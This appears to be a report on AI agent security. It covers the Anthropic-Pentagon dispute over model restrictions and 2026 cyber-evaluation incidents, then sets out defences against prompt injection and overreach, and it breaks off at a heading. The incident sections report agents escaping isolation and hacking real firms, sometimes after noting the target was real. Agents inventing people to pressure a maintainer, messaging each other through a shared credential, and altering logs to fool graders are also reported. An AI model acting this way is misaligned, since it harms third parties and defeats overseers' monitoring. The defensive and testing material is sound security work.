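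Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. He accepted that the defence department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

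Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded the company from defence work under two laws. Anthropic challenged each decision in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, secretly add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin found that openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that description, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also noted that the department's negotiator wrote to Anthropic on 4 March, after the designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

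The department won two to one in Washington on 25 September. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulating it, even if Anthropic's motives are good. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he distinguished Lin's ruling because it interpreted a narrower law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because the words around "otherwise manipulate" describe hostile and deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforces terms the government dislikes.

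The two courts also describe one important incident differently. The department said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. The D.C. Circuit treated this as a dispute about whether the contract allowed the use, which left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin found that an unnamed executive had made a comment to a software vendor, that the record contained no explanation of the concern, and that Amodei had since told the department he had no objection. Outsiders can't resolve this difference because the details of the operation are not public.

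After the two rulings, Lin's injunction still blocks the exclusion under the first law, but the department can keep Claude out of its contracts under the second, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The department had set a deadline of 30 September to end its dealings with Anthropic. The Washington ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes.

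Anthropic has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

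### Whether the buyer can inspect and freeze the model

In court the department first claimed that Anthropic might change Claude or shut it off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered by describing how the models reach the department, and the government offered no evidence against his account. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which runs on systems that Anthropic can't enter. The model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't alter it or switch it off. Updating it means training a replacement, which cloud companies and the department test before anyone uses it in operations.

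If this is right, the department can freeze Claude Gov by declining the next version. A frozen model keeps its tested behaviour but also its known weaknesses, including any prompt injection attackers have learned to use against it. It will also fall behind an enemy's newer models. When the Washington court refused to suspend the ban in April, it noted that the department relies on Anthropic for regular updates. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

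A model that is frozen on delivery can't "drift", which is how Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, described the risk that Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. But the model's answers can still get worse when the retrieved documents change, when an administrator rewrites the instructions or when the enemy adopts tactics that were not in the training data. The buyer therefore also needs to keep a fixed version of the instructions and software, and to repeat its tests when the work changes.

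Inspecting a model is harder than freezing it. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. This can find common errors, but it is much less likely to find behaviour that appears only in response to a rare phrase or situation, and nobody can yet read a model's internal numbers the way a programmer reads source code. The department later relied on this gap to argue that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update that passed the tests. Lin replied that many defence software suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Her answer defeats the case against Anthropic in particular, but the technical problem remains for every supplier.

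A buyer may also want to modify a model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the department needs to be able to modify and upgrade its AI systems, for example to make sure new training data doesn't harm performance. Having a copy of the model doesn't give the department the legal right to do this, so the contract has to grant that right.

### Whether the supplier can restrict or withdraw it

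A supplier can limit a model through the contract, through training or by controlling the computers it runs on. Anthropic's two bans were contractual. Lin found that the company had no technical way to enforce them on Claude Gov, so the department could have broken them and kept using the model. Claude Gov has software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block an answer.

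Training is different, because a refusal learned in training remains wherever the model is deployed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists these refusals among the evidence that persuaded the Washington court. Anthropic says it worked promptly with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which is a different model, but it gives buyers good reason to test a model for refusals on their own tasks before relying on it, since a refusal during an operation does as much harm whether or not anyone intended it.

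A supplier has the most power over how customers use its technology when it runs the service itself. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and that it had reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's data. An Israeli official told reporters the decision had not damaged the army's capabilities. Microsoft could disable the services because it was running the computers, whereas Anthropic says it can't do the same to the Pentagon.

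A supplier that can't switch off its model can still refuse to sell the next version, and a government can also end its own access. The Pentagon's leadership, not Anthropic, made the decision that forced its staff and contractors to replace Claude. National Law Review warns that the Washington ruling could apply to much more ordinary products, such as an online service whose supplier can suspend customers who don't pay, or an application that its developer can update.

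The department says that offering several models on GenAI.mil protects it against dependence on one company. This helps only if a second model can replace the first, so the military has to test the second model on the same tasks before it needs to switch. Several suppliers may also depend on the same cloud company, in which case a failure there can stop all of them.

### The 2026 defence authorisation act

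The US National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, has two main provisions on the security of military AI. One of these, Section 1512, requires the defence department to adopt a policy for protecting its AI systems throughout their working life. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, prompt injection, data leaks and attacks through suppliers, and provide for testing and monitoring.

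Section 1513 calls for a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI the department buys. The department must then write these standards into its procurement rules so that they bind contractors. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering and theft, and set the strictest requirements for the most sensitive systems.

These provisions mainly address attackers, so they would not have settled the argument between Anthropic and the department over what an honest supplier may refuse. A military buyer still has to agree in the contract how long it may keep an old version of the model, who may modify that version, which tasks the model will refuse, and how much notice the supplier must give before it stops providing new versions.

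## Limiting permissions, network access and actions

Good contract terms don't stop a running agent from accessing a system it should never access. In 2026 several AI developers and a government institute found that their agents had accessed such systems during security tests. These tests measure how well a model can attack computers, so that its developer knows what safeguards the model needs before release.

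### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents on isolated machines without direct internet access, but they could install programs through an internal package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited an unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. They then looked for the answers to their tasks at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Using credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, they broke into part of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

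The package service was a deliberate gap in the isolation, so the network limit depended on that one program being secure. OpenAI had also given many agents the same credential for the service, and the agents used it to leave messages for one another.

Staff had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service, so it took the service offline and blocked the flaws it knew about. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

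Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to join in the messaging.

### The tests run by Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each task was to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the test machines, from a testing firm called Irregular, were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.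 It says checking every network path beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

In four of the six runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials there and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

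Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' behaviour. This is fair to the extent that Anthropic had told the models to attack and wrongly told them they were offline. It is less convincing for the four Opus runs, because in each the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack.

Irregular's tests affected other developers too. According to a Meta statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Asked to retrieve information from a fictional company, Gemini guessed a password at a real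 company with the same name. It entered the other two with credentials it had found in public online repositories. Google says the model stopped in all three cases. OpenAI (2026) said in August that two outside testing partners had identified similar incidents involving its models.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says its staff usually check that a fictional company's name is not in use, but they missed a little-known real domain, and the test environment had unintended internet access. The firm says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It adds that existing monitoring tools were little help because they also flag the attacks that the test is supposed to produce.

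Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three. Either way, the incidents share a testing firm and an error about internet access, so they are not independent measurements of how often agents overreach.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, covers 122 runs by seven models on simulated networks. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. It also turned off the developers' classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity, to measure what the models could do without them.

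In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

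This test lacked the detailed network limits that AISI uses in its other evaluations. The instructions did not forbid agents from acting on the live internet or deceiving people, and AISI did not monitor the runs in real time. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Errors in some prompts implied that the challenge could not be solved within the rules, but agents also overreached in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

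### Why ordinary use is different

All these tests asked a model to attack something, and most ran without the safeguards that customers get. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the software and instructions it provides for customers can reduce a model's tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Both companies have an interest in making these claims, but an agent that compares contracts is clearly much less likely to start attacking servers than one asked to break into them.

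The tests also don't reliably show how often incidents happen in ordinary work. Anthropic found incidents in about 0.004% of the runs it reviewed, while AISI found them in 8.2%, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. Every AISI run had open internet access, whereas Anthropic counted all runs in which Claude could have obtained it.

The set-up mistakes are much more likely to recur elsewhere. Any organisation can give several agents the same credential, accidentally leave a network path open, or tell a model that it has no internet access without checking whether that is true.

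### Permissions and checks at every call

An agent working for a user should have only those of the user's permissions that the task requires. If a junior analyst can't disable accounts, the agent can't do it on the analyst's behalf, so it can't become a confused deputy for that analyst. This limit doesn't protect data the user is allowed to read from attacks like EchoLeak, which worked within the employee's own permissions.

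The main drawback of limiting an agent's access is the administrative work. Someone has to work out what each task needs, and the agent fails when that person leaves something out. An agent that starts automatically, such as Microsoft's phishing triage agent, is not acting on a user's request, so it needs its own account with a short list of permitted actions.

Each agent should also have its own identity. If several agents share a credential, an administrator may be unable to tell which agent took an action, or to block one without blocking the others. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work in early July, after agents had taken over the package service.

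Permissions can change during a session, and an agent can use a permitted tool on the wrong target. Ordinary software between the agent and its tools, often called a gateway, can check that each call is still permitted and has an appropriate target. For example, it might let an agent disable an account only if the account is the subject of the open alert and does not belong to an administrator. It might also allow no more than three such actions in an hour.

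These rules are easier to write for narrow tools. A gateway can easily check a request to restart one named service, but it is much harder to anticipate everything that a tool for running any command could do. Some of the commands planted in LogJack, for example, would have downloaded an attacker's program.

Checks at every call add a small delay and need regular maintenance. They will also refuse some legitimate requests, perhaps during a real attack, because incidents sometimes require unusual actions. Even when a gateway confirms that an action is within the rules, the agent's reason for it may be false.

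### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires after a few minutes is of little use to someone who steals it and tries it later. The intruder in the Vercel case probably relied on tokens that Context.ai had stored, and the agents in the Hugging Face and Google cases found credentials that people had left in public places. Many of these credentials would probably have been useless if they had expired within an hour.

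The issuing service can narrow a credential further, for example to one action on one account. Every agent then depends on that service and cannot work if it fails. An attacker who takes control of it can issue new credentials, so expiry dates no longer offer protection. OpenAI's agents at one point obtained the means to create new administrator credentials for the package service, so they could replace any that expired. Long tasks also need renewals, and each renewal should repeat the permission check instead of extending the old credential.

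### Closed outbound channels

Blocking all connections except those on a short list removes one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta. It prevents an agent from sending client data to an attacker. It also prevents the agent from fetching further instructions, as Copilot did in the Reprompt attack. It would have prevented the break-ins in Irregular's tests, because the models there got out through an open connection. It does not prevent harmful actions inside the network, such as closing an alert about a real threat.

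In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got out through another program that had a network connection, much as EchoLeak and SearchLeak used approved Microsoft addresses. The inventory should therefore record what each permitted service can contact, and the agent must not be able to edit the list of permitted services. OpenAI has since put separate controls around each agent's machine and the wider network, so that a fault in one should not let an agent past the other. It also restricts changes to both sets of controls.

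A team can test the block by running a simple program on the agent's machine that tries to reach an outside address. The team should do this before each deployment and after every network change, since people open paths by mistake.

A contract-review agent may need no internet access, but a threat intelligence agent without it can read only what the team has already collected. One compromise is a service that fetches approved pages and keeps copies for the agent. OpenAI now limits its high-risk research work to a service of this kind, and AISI has decided that staff must justify internet access for each evaluation.

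### Isolation

An isolated agent runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software keeps separate from the rest of the system. If the agent runs a malicious program, the damage should stay on that machine, which the team can delete and replace.

Isolation protects the organisation's own systems better than it protects outsiders. AISI's agents never tried to break out of their virtual machines, and AISI's other systems stayed safe. But the virtual machines had internet access, so the agents could still contact strangers and attack a public project.

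Agents also need isolation from one another, because an agent that reads an attacker's text can pass it to others. In AISI's test, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used the accounts and files described in those messages. OpenAI's agents communicated through the package service. Running the agents on separate machines did not prevent this in either case, because they could all read from and write to the same service.

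Starting every case on a clean machine takes more computing, delays the start of work and erases useful memory. A SOC agent set up this way has no record of seeing the same attacker yesterday. The team can keep such facts in a database whose entries analysts approve, but approval takes time and the database again gives cases a small shared channel.

### Reversible actions

Where a task allows it, tools should limit an agent to actions that someone can undo. The agent can move an email to quarantine instead of deleting it, block an address for an hour instead of permanently, or save a reply as a draft. This limit helps whether a harmful action results from a mistake, an injected instruction or overreach. If the report about Kiro is right, the Amazon agent would have caused a much shorter outage if its tools had let it do no more than switch the service off.

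Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. In Anthropic's test, the registry removed the malicious package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Similarly, recalling an email doesn't help once a competitor has read it. An action that discloses information should therefore count as irreversible, even if the software can undo it.

The organisation also needs an accurate record of what the agent changed, stored where the agent can't edit it. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. In the cases it observed, these attempts did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors read.

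Reversible actions have the drawback of leaving the threat nearby. Quarantined malware takes up storage and someone might release it, and a temporary block may expire while the attacker is still active.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The limits described so far restrict the damage after a model has followed an attacker's text. Published prompt-based defences have failed against attackers who adapt to them. Some designers therefore keep untrusted text away from the component that chooses actions.

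Willison proposed a version of this in 2023 that uses a planner model, which chooses the steps and calls the tools but never receives untrusted text, and a reader model, which processes that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes the reader's answers to the tools, so the planner can refer to "the address in the email" without receiving the address itself. An instruction in the email can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change a value, for example by making the reader return the attacker's address instead of the client's.

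CaMeL, a system developed at Google, Google DeepMind and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, adds control over these values. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describe how it handles a request:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
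3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the reader extracts it in a fixed format, such as an email address or a date.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may see it. Anything it computes from a value keeps that value's labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with security rules written in code. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

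Suppose an analyst asks the system to summarise a reported email and send the summary to the employee who reported it. The email contains a sentence claiming that the employee's address has changed. The reader might return the false address, but the address would carry a label showing that it came from the email. A rule that recipients' addresses must come from the staff directory would then stop the message.

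The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. In the revised paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It also processed nearly three times as much text as the undefended system, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

"Provable" here means that the interpreter enforces its rules whatever the models output. The guarantee is only as good as the rules and labels that people write. For example, the label "from the SIEM" would be too broad, because labels have to distinguish log fields that attackers can write from those that the organisation's own systems fill in.

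CaMeL also can't ensure that the reader's conclusions are true. If a malicious email causes the reader to classify it as harmless, the verdict is false even though the plan hasn't changed. This matters a great deal in alert triage, where the task is to reach a verdict. A SOC can prohibit actions based on verdicts drawn from untrusted text, but then a person has to approve every closure. The design suits tasks with predictable steps, such as collecting records for an analyst, but is poorly suited to a request to "do what this document asks", because the planner has no access to the document.

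Simpler designs are less flexible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes an agent that picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. Such an agent may be able to route a request to the right team, but it could not investigate an intrusion, where each search depends on the results of the last.

### Human approval

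Many organisations rely on a person to approve the actions these limits allow. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and an analyst spends 30 seconds on each, approving them takes 100 minutes. In 30 seconds, the analyst can read the agent's explanation but usually can't open the logs it is based on. A hurried approval therefore adds little protection, although the action will be recorded as checked by a person.

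An analyst might need five minutes to check the evidence for a request properly, so 200 requests would take 1,000 minutes, or just over two eight-hour shifts. If fixed rules could handle 190 of them, the analyst could check the other ten in 50 minutes. The rules should handle only actions that are easy to undo and do little harm while in effect.

Human review had mixed results in the 2026 incidents. The maintainer in AISI's test rejected the malicious code despite pressure from several invented people. Two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff investigated an alert and connected it to agents misusing the package service, but they did not recognise how serious it was and let the test continue. AISI notes that in several instances in its own case, the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

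A reviewer who approves one step at a time can also miss a harmful sequence made up of steps that look harmless. An agent might ask to search for a client's name, save a file and then email a colleague, and the reviewer may not notice that the file contains another client's data. The approval screen should therefore show the earlier steps in the task. It should take the action and its target from the tool call, not from the model's description, and show the original evidence beside them. If nobody answers, the software should refuse the request.

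A second model can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI offers a mode in which another model examines calls that need extra permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But a reviewing model that reads the same untrusted text can also follow instructions in it, so it is more useful for choosing which requests a person should examine than for replacing that person.

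### Disabling an account

Two hypothetical attacks that involve disabling an account show how these limits work together. In the first, an analyst asks an agent to investigate a suspicious login by a payroll clerk. An attacker has planted text in a log entry claiming that company procedure requires the agent to disable the night-shift administrator's account. The attacker wants the administrator locked out during a break-in.

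In the second attack, the attacker enters wrong passwords for the payroll manager's account until the SIEM raises a genuine alert. An agent investigating the alert may decide to disable the account, even without a hidden instruction to do so. If this happens on payday, staff could go unpaid.

| Limit | Planted instruction | Deliberate failed logins |
|---|---|---|
| Separate planner | Stops it, because the plan covers only the clerk's account | Lets it through, because the alert is about the manager's account |
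| User's permissions | Stop it if the analyst can't disable administrators | Let it through, because the analyst can disable staff accounts |
| Check at the call | Stops it, because the administrator is not in the alert | Lets it through, because the manager is |
| Short-lived credential | The gateway never issues one | Works for this account for five minutes, so the agent can't disable others with it |
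| Closed outbound channels | Don't affect the action | Don't affect the action |
| Isolation | Keeps the agent from reaching the directory except through the gateway | Has the same effect, but the gateway allows the action |
| Human approval | Stops it if the analyst notices the wrong account | Stops it if the analyst sees that every login failed, or phones the manager |
| Reversible action | Lets staff restore the account, perhaps after the break-in | Lets staff restore the account, perhaps after a missed payment |

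Several limits can stop the planted instruction, so the SOC could get one wrong and still block it. Only human approval can stop the second attack, because the agent's request follows every rule but rests on a wrong conclusion. The analyst needs the login records to catch the error, since the agent's summary might mention "repeated suspicious activity" but not that nobody got in.

Waiting for approval also gives a real intruder more time, because the account stays open while the analyst checks. The SOC could require approval before the agent disables accounts belonging to administrators and a few critical staff, and let it disable other accounts immediately for an hour. An analyst would review each case within that hour, because a real intruder could log in again if the account were restored automatically without a review.

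## Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

How much an agent may do without an analyst's approval depends on how often it is wrong, which a team can only learn by testing its own system. The plan below has six stages, each with a result that should stop the project until someone fixes the cause. The team should write down these stopping results before it sees any scores, because people tend to choose more lenient ones afterwards.

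| Stage | What the team does | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the task | Writes down what the agent decides and which outcomes are unacceptable | Nobody knows how the team would notice such an outcome |
| 2. Build test cases | Collects past work with known answers | Experts disagree about the answers, or there are too few real attacks |
| 3. Measure accuracy | Runs the cases without an attacker | The miss rate could be above the agreed limit, or a simple filter does as well |
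| 4. Attack the agent | Plants text wherever outsiders can write | Any attack causes an unacceptable action, or false verdicts exceed the agreed limit |
| 5. Run it beside staff | Gives it live work but ignores its decisions | It would have caused an unacceptable outcome, or it adds more work than it saves |
| 6. Widen its use | Adds tasks and permissions in steps | It fails a planted test, or someone changes the system without retesting it |

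### The task and the test cases

A phishing triage agent's task might be to close reports of harmless emails and leave the rest to an analyst. Unacceptable outcomes might include sending case data outside the organisation, disabling an account that the alert doesn't mention, and closing a report about an email used to steal a password. Ordinary software can prevent the first two. The third depends on the agent's judgement, so the team needs to limit how often it happens, for example by requiring a miss rate below 5%.

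Some projects should end before launch. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with partner agencies in four other countries, recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice rules out most of the work in these fields. A team that goes ahead anyway can start with the cases where a mistake would do the least harm.

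The test cases should come from the organisation's own records, because a vendor's samples won't include the organisation's faulty programs and usual false alarms. But analysts may have closed some real attacks by mistake, so two of them should relabel each case from the original evidence. The team can add attacks it discovered late and have its own testers carry out others. It should also hide some cases from whoever writes the agent's instructions. Otherwise, that person may adjust the instructions to fit those cases, and the score will be too high.

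### How many tests are enough

Suppose an agent fails each independent test with probability *p*. It then passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 120 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/120, or 2.5%. The agent may be much better than that, but the tests can't show it. The 3/n shortcut overstates the limit for small samples, so the full equation is better for them. By that equation, an agent that caught all five attacks in a test could still have a miss rate as high as 45%.

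The next table shows how many attack cases a team needs for 95% confidence that the miss rate is below its limit.

| Attacks missed in the test | Cases needed for a limit of 5% | Cases needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The team has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it starts with 59 and adds more after each miss until the result looks good enough, its confidence is lower than 95%. Harmless cases don't count towards these totals, although the team needs them to measure false escalations.

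The cases also have to be independent. Fifty-nine alerts from one break-in are closer to one case than to 59, because an agent that misunderstands the first will probably misunderstand the others. ALERT-BENCH has this problem, since nearly all its attack alerts came from two detection rules. A team should count separate incidents and include several kinds of attack.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate gives less protection when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 95% chance in 3,000. LLRX's *Prompt Injection* applies the same calculation to a law firm whose defences stop all but one in 10,000 attempts, and finds a 63% chance of at least one success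 after 10,000 attempts.

An agent that passed 120 hostile tests could still have a failure rate of 2.5%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 92% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. (Only hostile texts count as attempts, so a mailbox that receives 10,000 emails may get very few.)

These calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. But a success rate of one in 1,000 could also mean that one text always works and the other 999 never do. In that case, an attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success, not 63%, while an attacker who has found the text that works will succeed every time.

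Some published attack success rates are higher than the formula predicts, and others are lower. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives rates for attacks from a public competition, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives them for an older benchmark.

| Model | One attempt | Measured over several attempts | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
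| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |

The formula overstates the risk here, probably because some of the test scenarios were easy to attack and attacks on others almost never succeeded. It can understate the risk from an attacker who reuses successful attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding. But when the researchers repeated successful attacks on the more robust models, including Claude, at least half worked again. An attacker who repeats a successful attack could therefore raise the chance of success from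 about one in 200 to one in two.

Attacks that worked in one scenario or on one model often worked on others too. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. The participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. But an attacker who buys the same commercial product as the target can practise on their own copy, and the target may never see the failed attempts.

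Feedback doesn't always help an attacker. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacking model had ten turns to make another model break its rules and could see why earlier turns had failed. In the first experiments, it did no better than if it had repeated its opening attempt independently. This may reflect the limits of this particular attacker more than the value of feedback, since better instructions later raised its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%.

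### Why fixed lists understate the risk

Testing an agent against a list of known attacks shows only how well it resists those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences that change only the prompt. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but software that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

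Lists of attacks also go out of date. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested models on a benchmark of attacks from an earlier competition, and within ten attempts the attacks succeeded against most models almost every time. About a year later, Anthropic stopped reporting results on that benchmark because its models resisted nearly all of the attacks and the scores no longer distinguished one model from another.

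A longer list of successful attacks doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on attacks that had worked against it. One tool had found 7,132 attacks and another 4,282. New attacks then hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. A test report should therefore count techniques as well as attempts.

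In the fourth stage, testers should know how the agent works and be free to change their attacks after each failure. They also need enough time. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest to attack an email assistant, the teams that eventually succeeded first failed an average of 89 times against the weakest type of defence and 506 times against the strongest. A few slow teams probably raised these averages, but a test that ended after 120 attempts could easily miss an attack that a patient team would find.

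The tests should run on the real model, because Pandey and Bhujang's simulator mispredicted which attacks would work. Someone should also check that the test machines are isolated. If an attack makes the agent call a forbidden tool, the team should remove the tool or add a check in ordinary software, not just reword the prompt. False verdicts are harder to block, so if attackers can cause them more often than the agreed limit allows, a person should decide those cases.

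### Behaviour under test

A model may behave better in a test than in actual use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation because developers train them to do well on important tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its assessment.

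A test environment often contains clues that it is a test, such as invented company names, a nearly empty mailbox or a problem with an unusually neat answer. Using copies of real cases removes some of these clues. The team can also compare the agent's behaviour in formal tests with its behaviour on similar live cases. If it searches more thoroughly or refuses more often during the tests, the test scores are unreliable. But similar behaviour in both settings doesn't prove that the agent failed to notice the test.

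### Running beside staff

In the fifth stage, the agent receives the same work as the analysts but can't change anything. The analysts should decide before seeing its verdict. Someone then reviews every disagreement and a sample of the cases where they agreed, because the agent and the analysts can miss the same attack.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes such a run for a program that monitors an agent's output for signs of invented content. On the first day, the program mistook repeated star ratings for invented content. This false alarm would have recurred daily and obscured real warnings. After a correction, the program ran for 26 days without an alarm, under rules that its developers had fixed in advance. By the full equation, 26 clean days still allow a false alarm on about 11% of days. They also don't show that the program would have caught a real failure during that time.

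Live work seldom includes enough attacks to measure the agent's miss rate. If ten in 10,000 alerts are real attacks, a SOC would need about 59,000 alerts to see 59 attacks. It can reach that number sooner by mixing known attack cases into the agent's copy of the alerts.

### Widening use by stages

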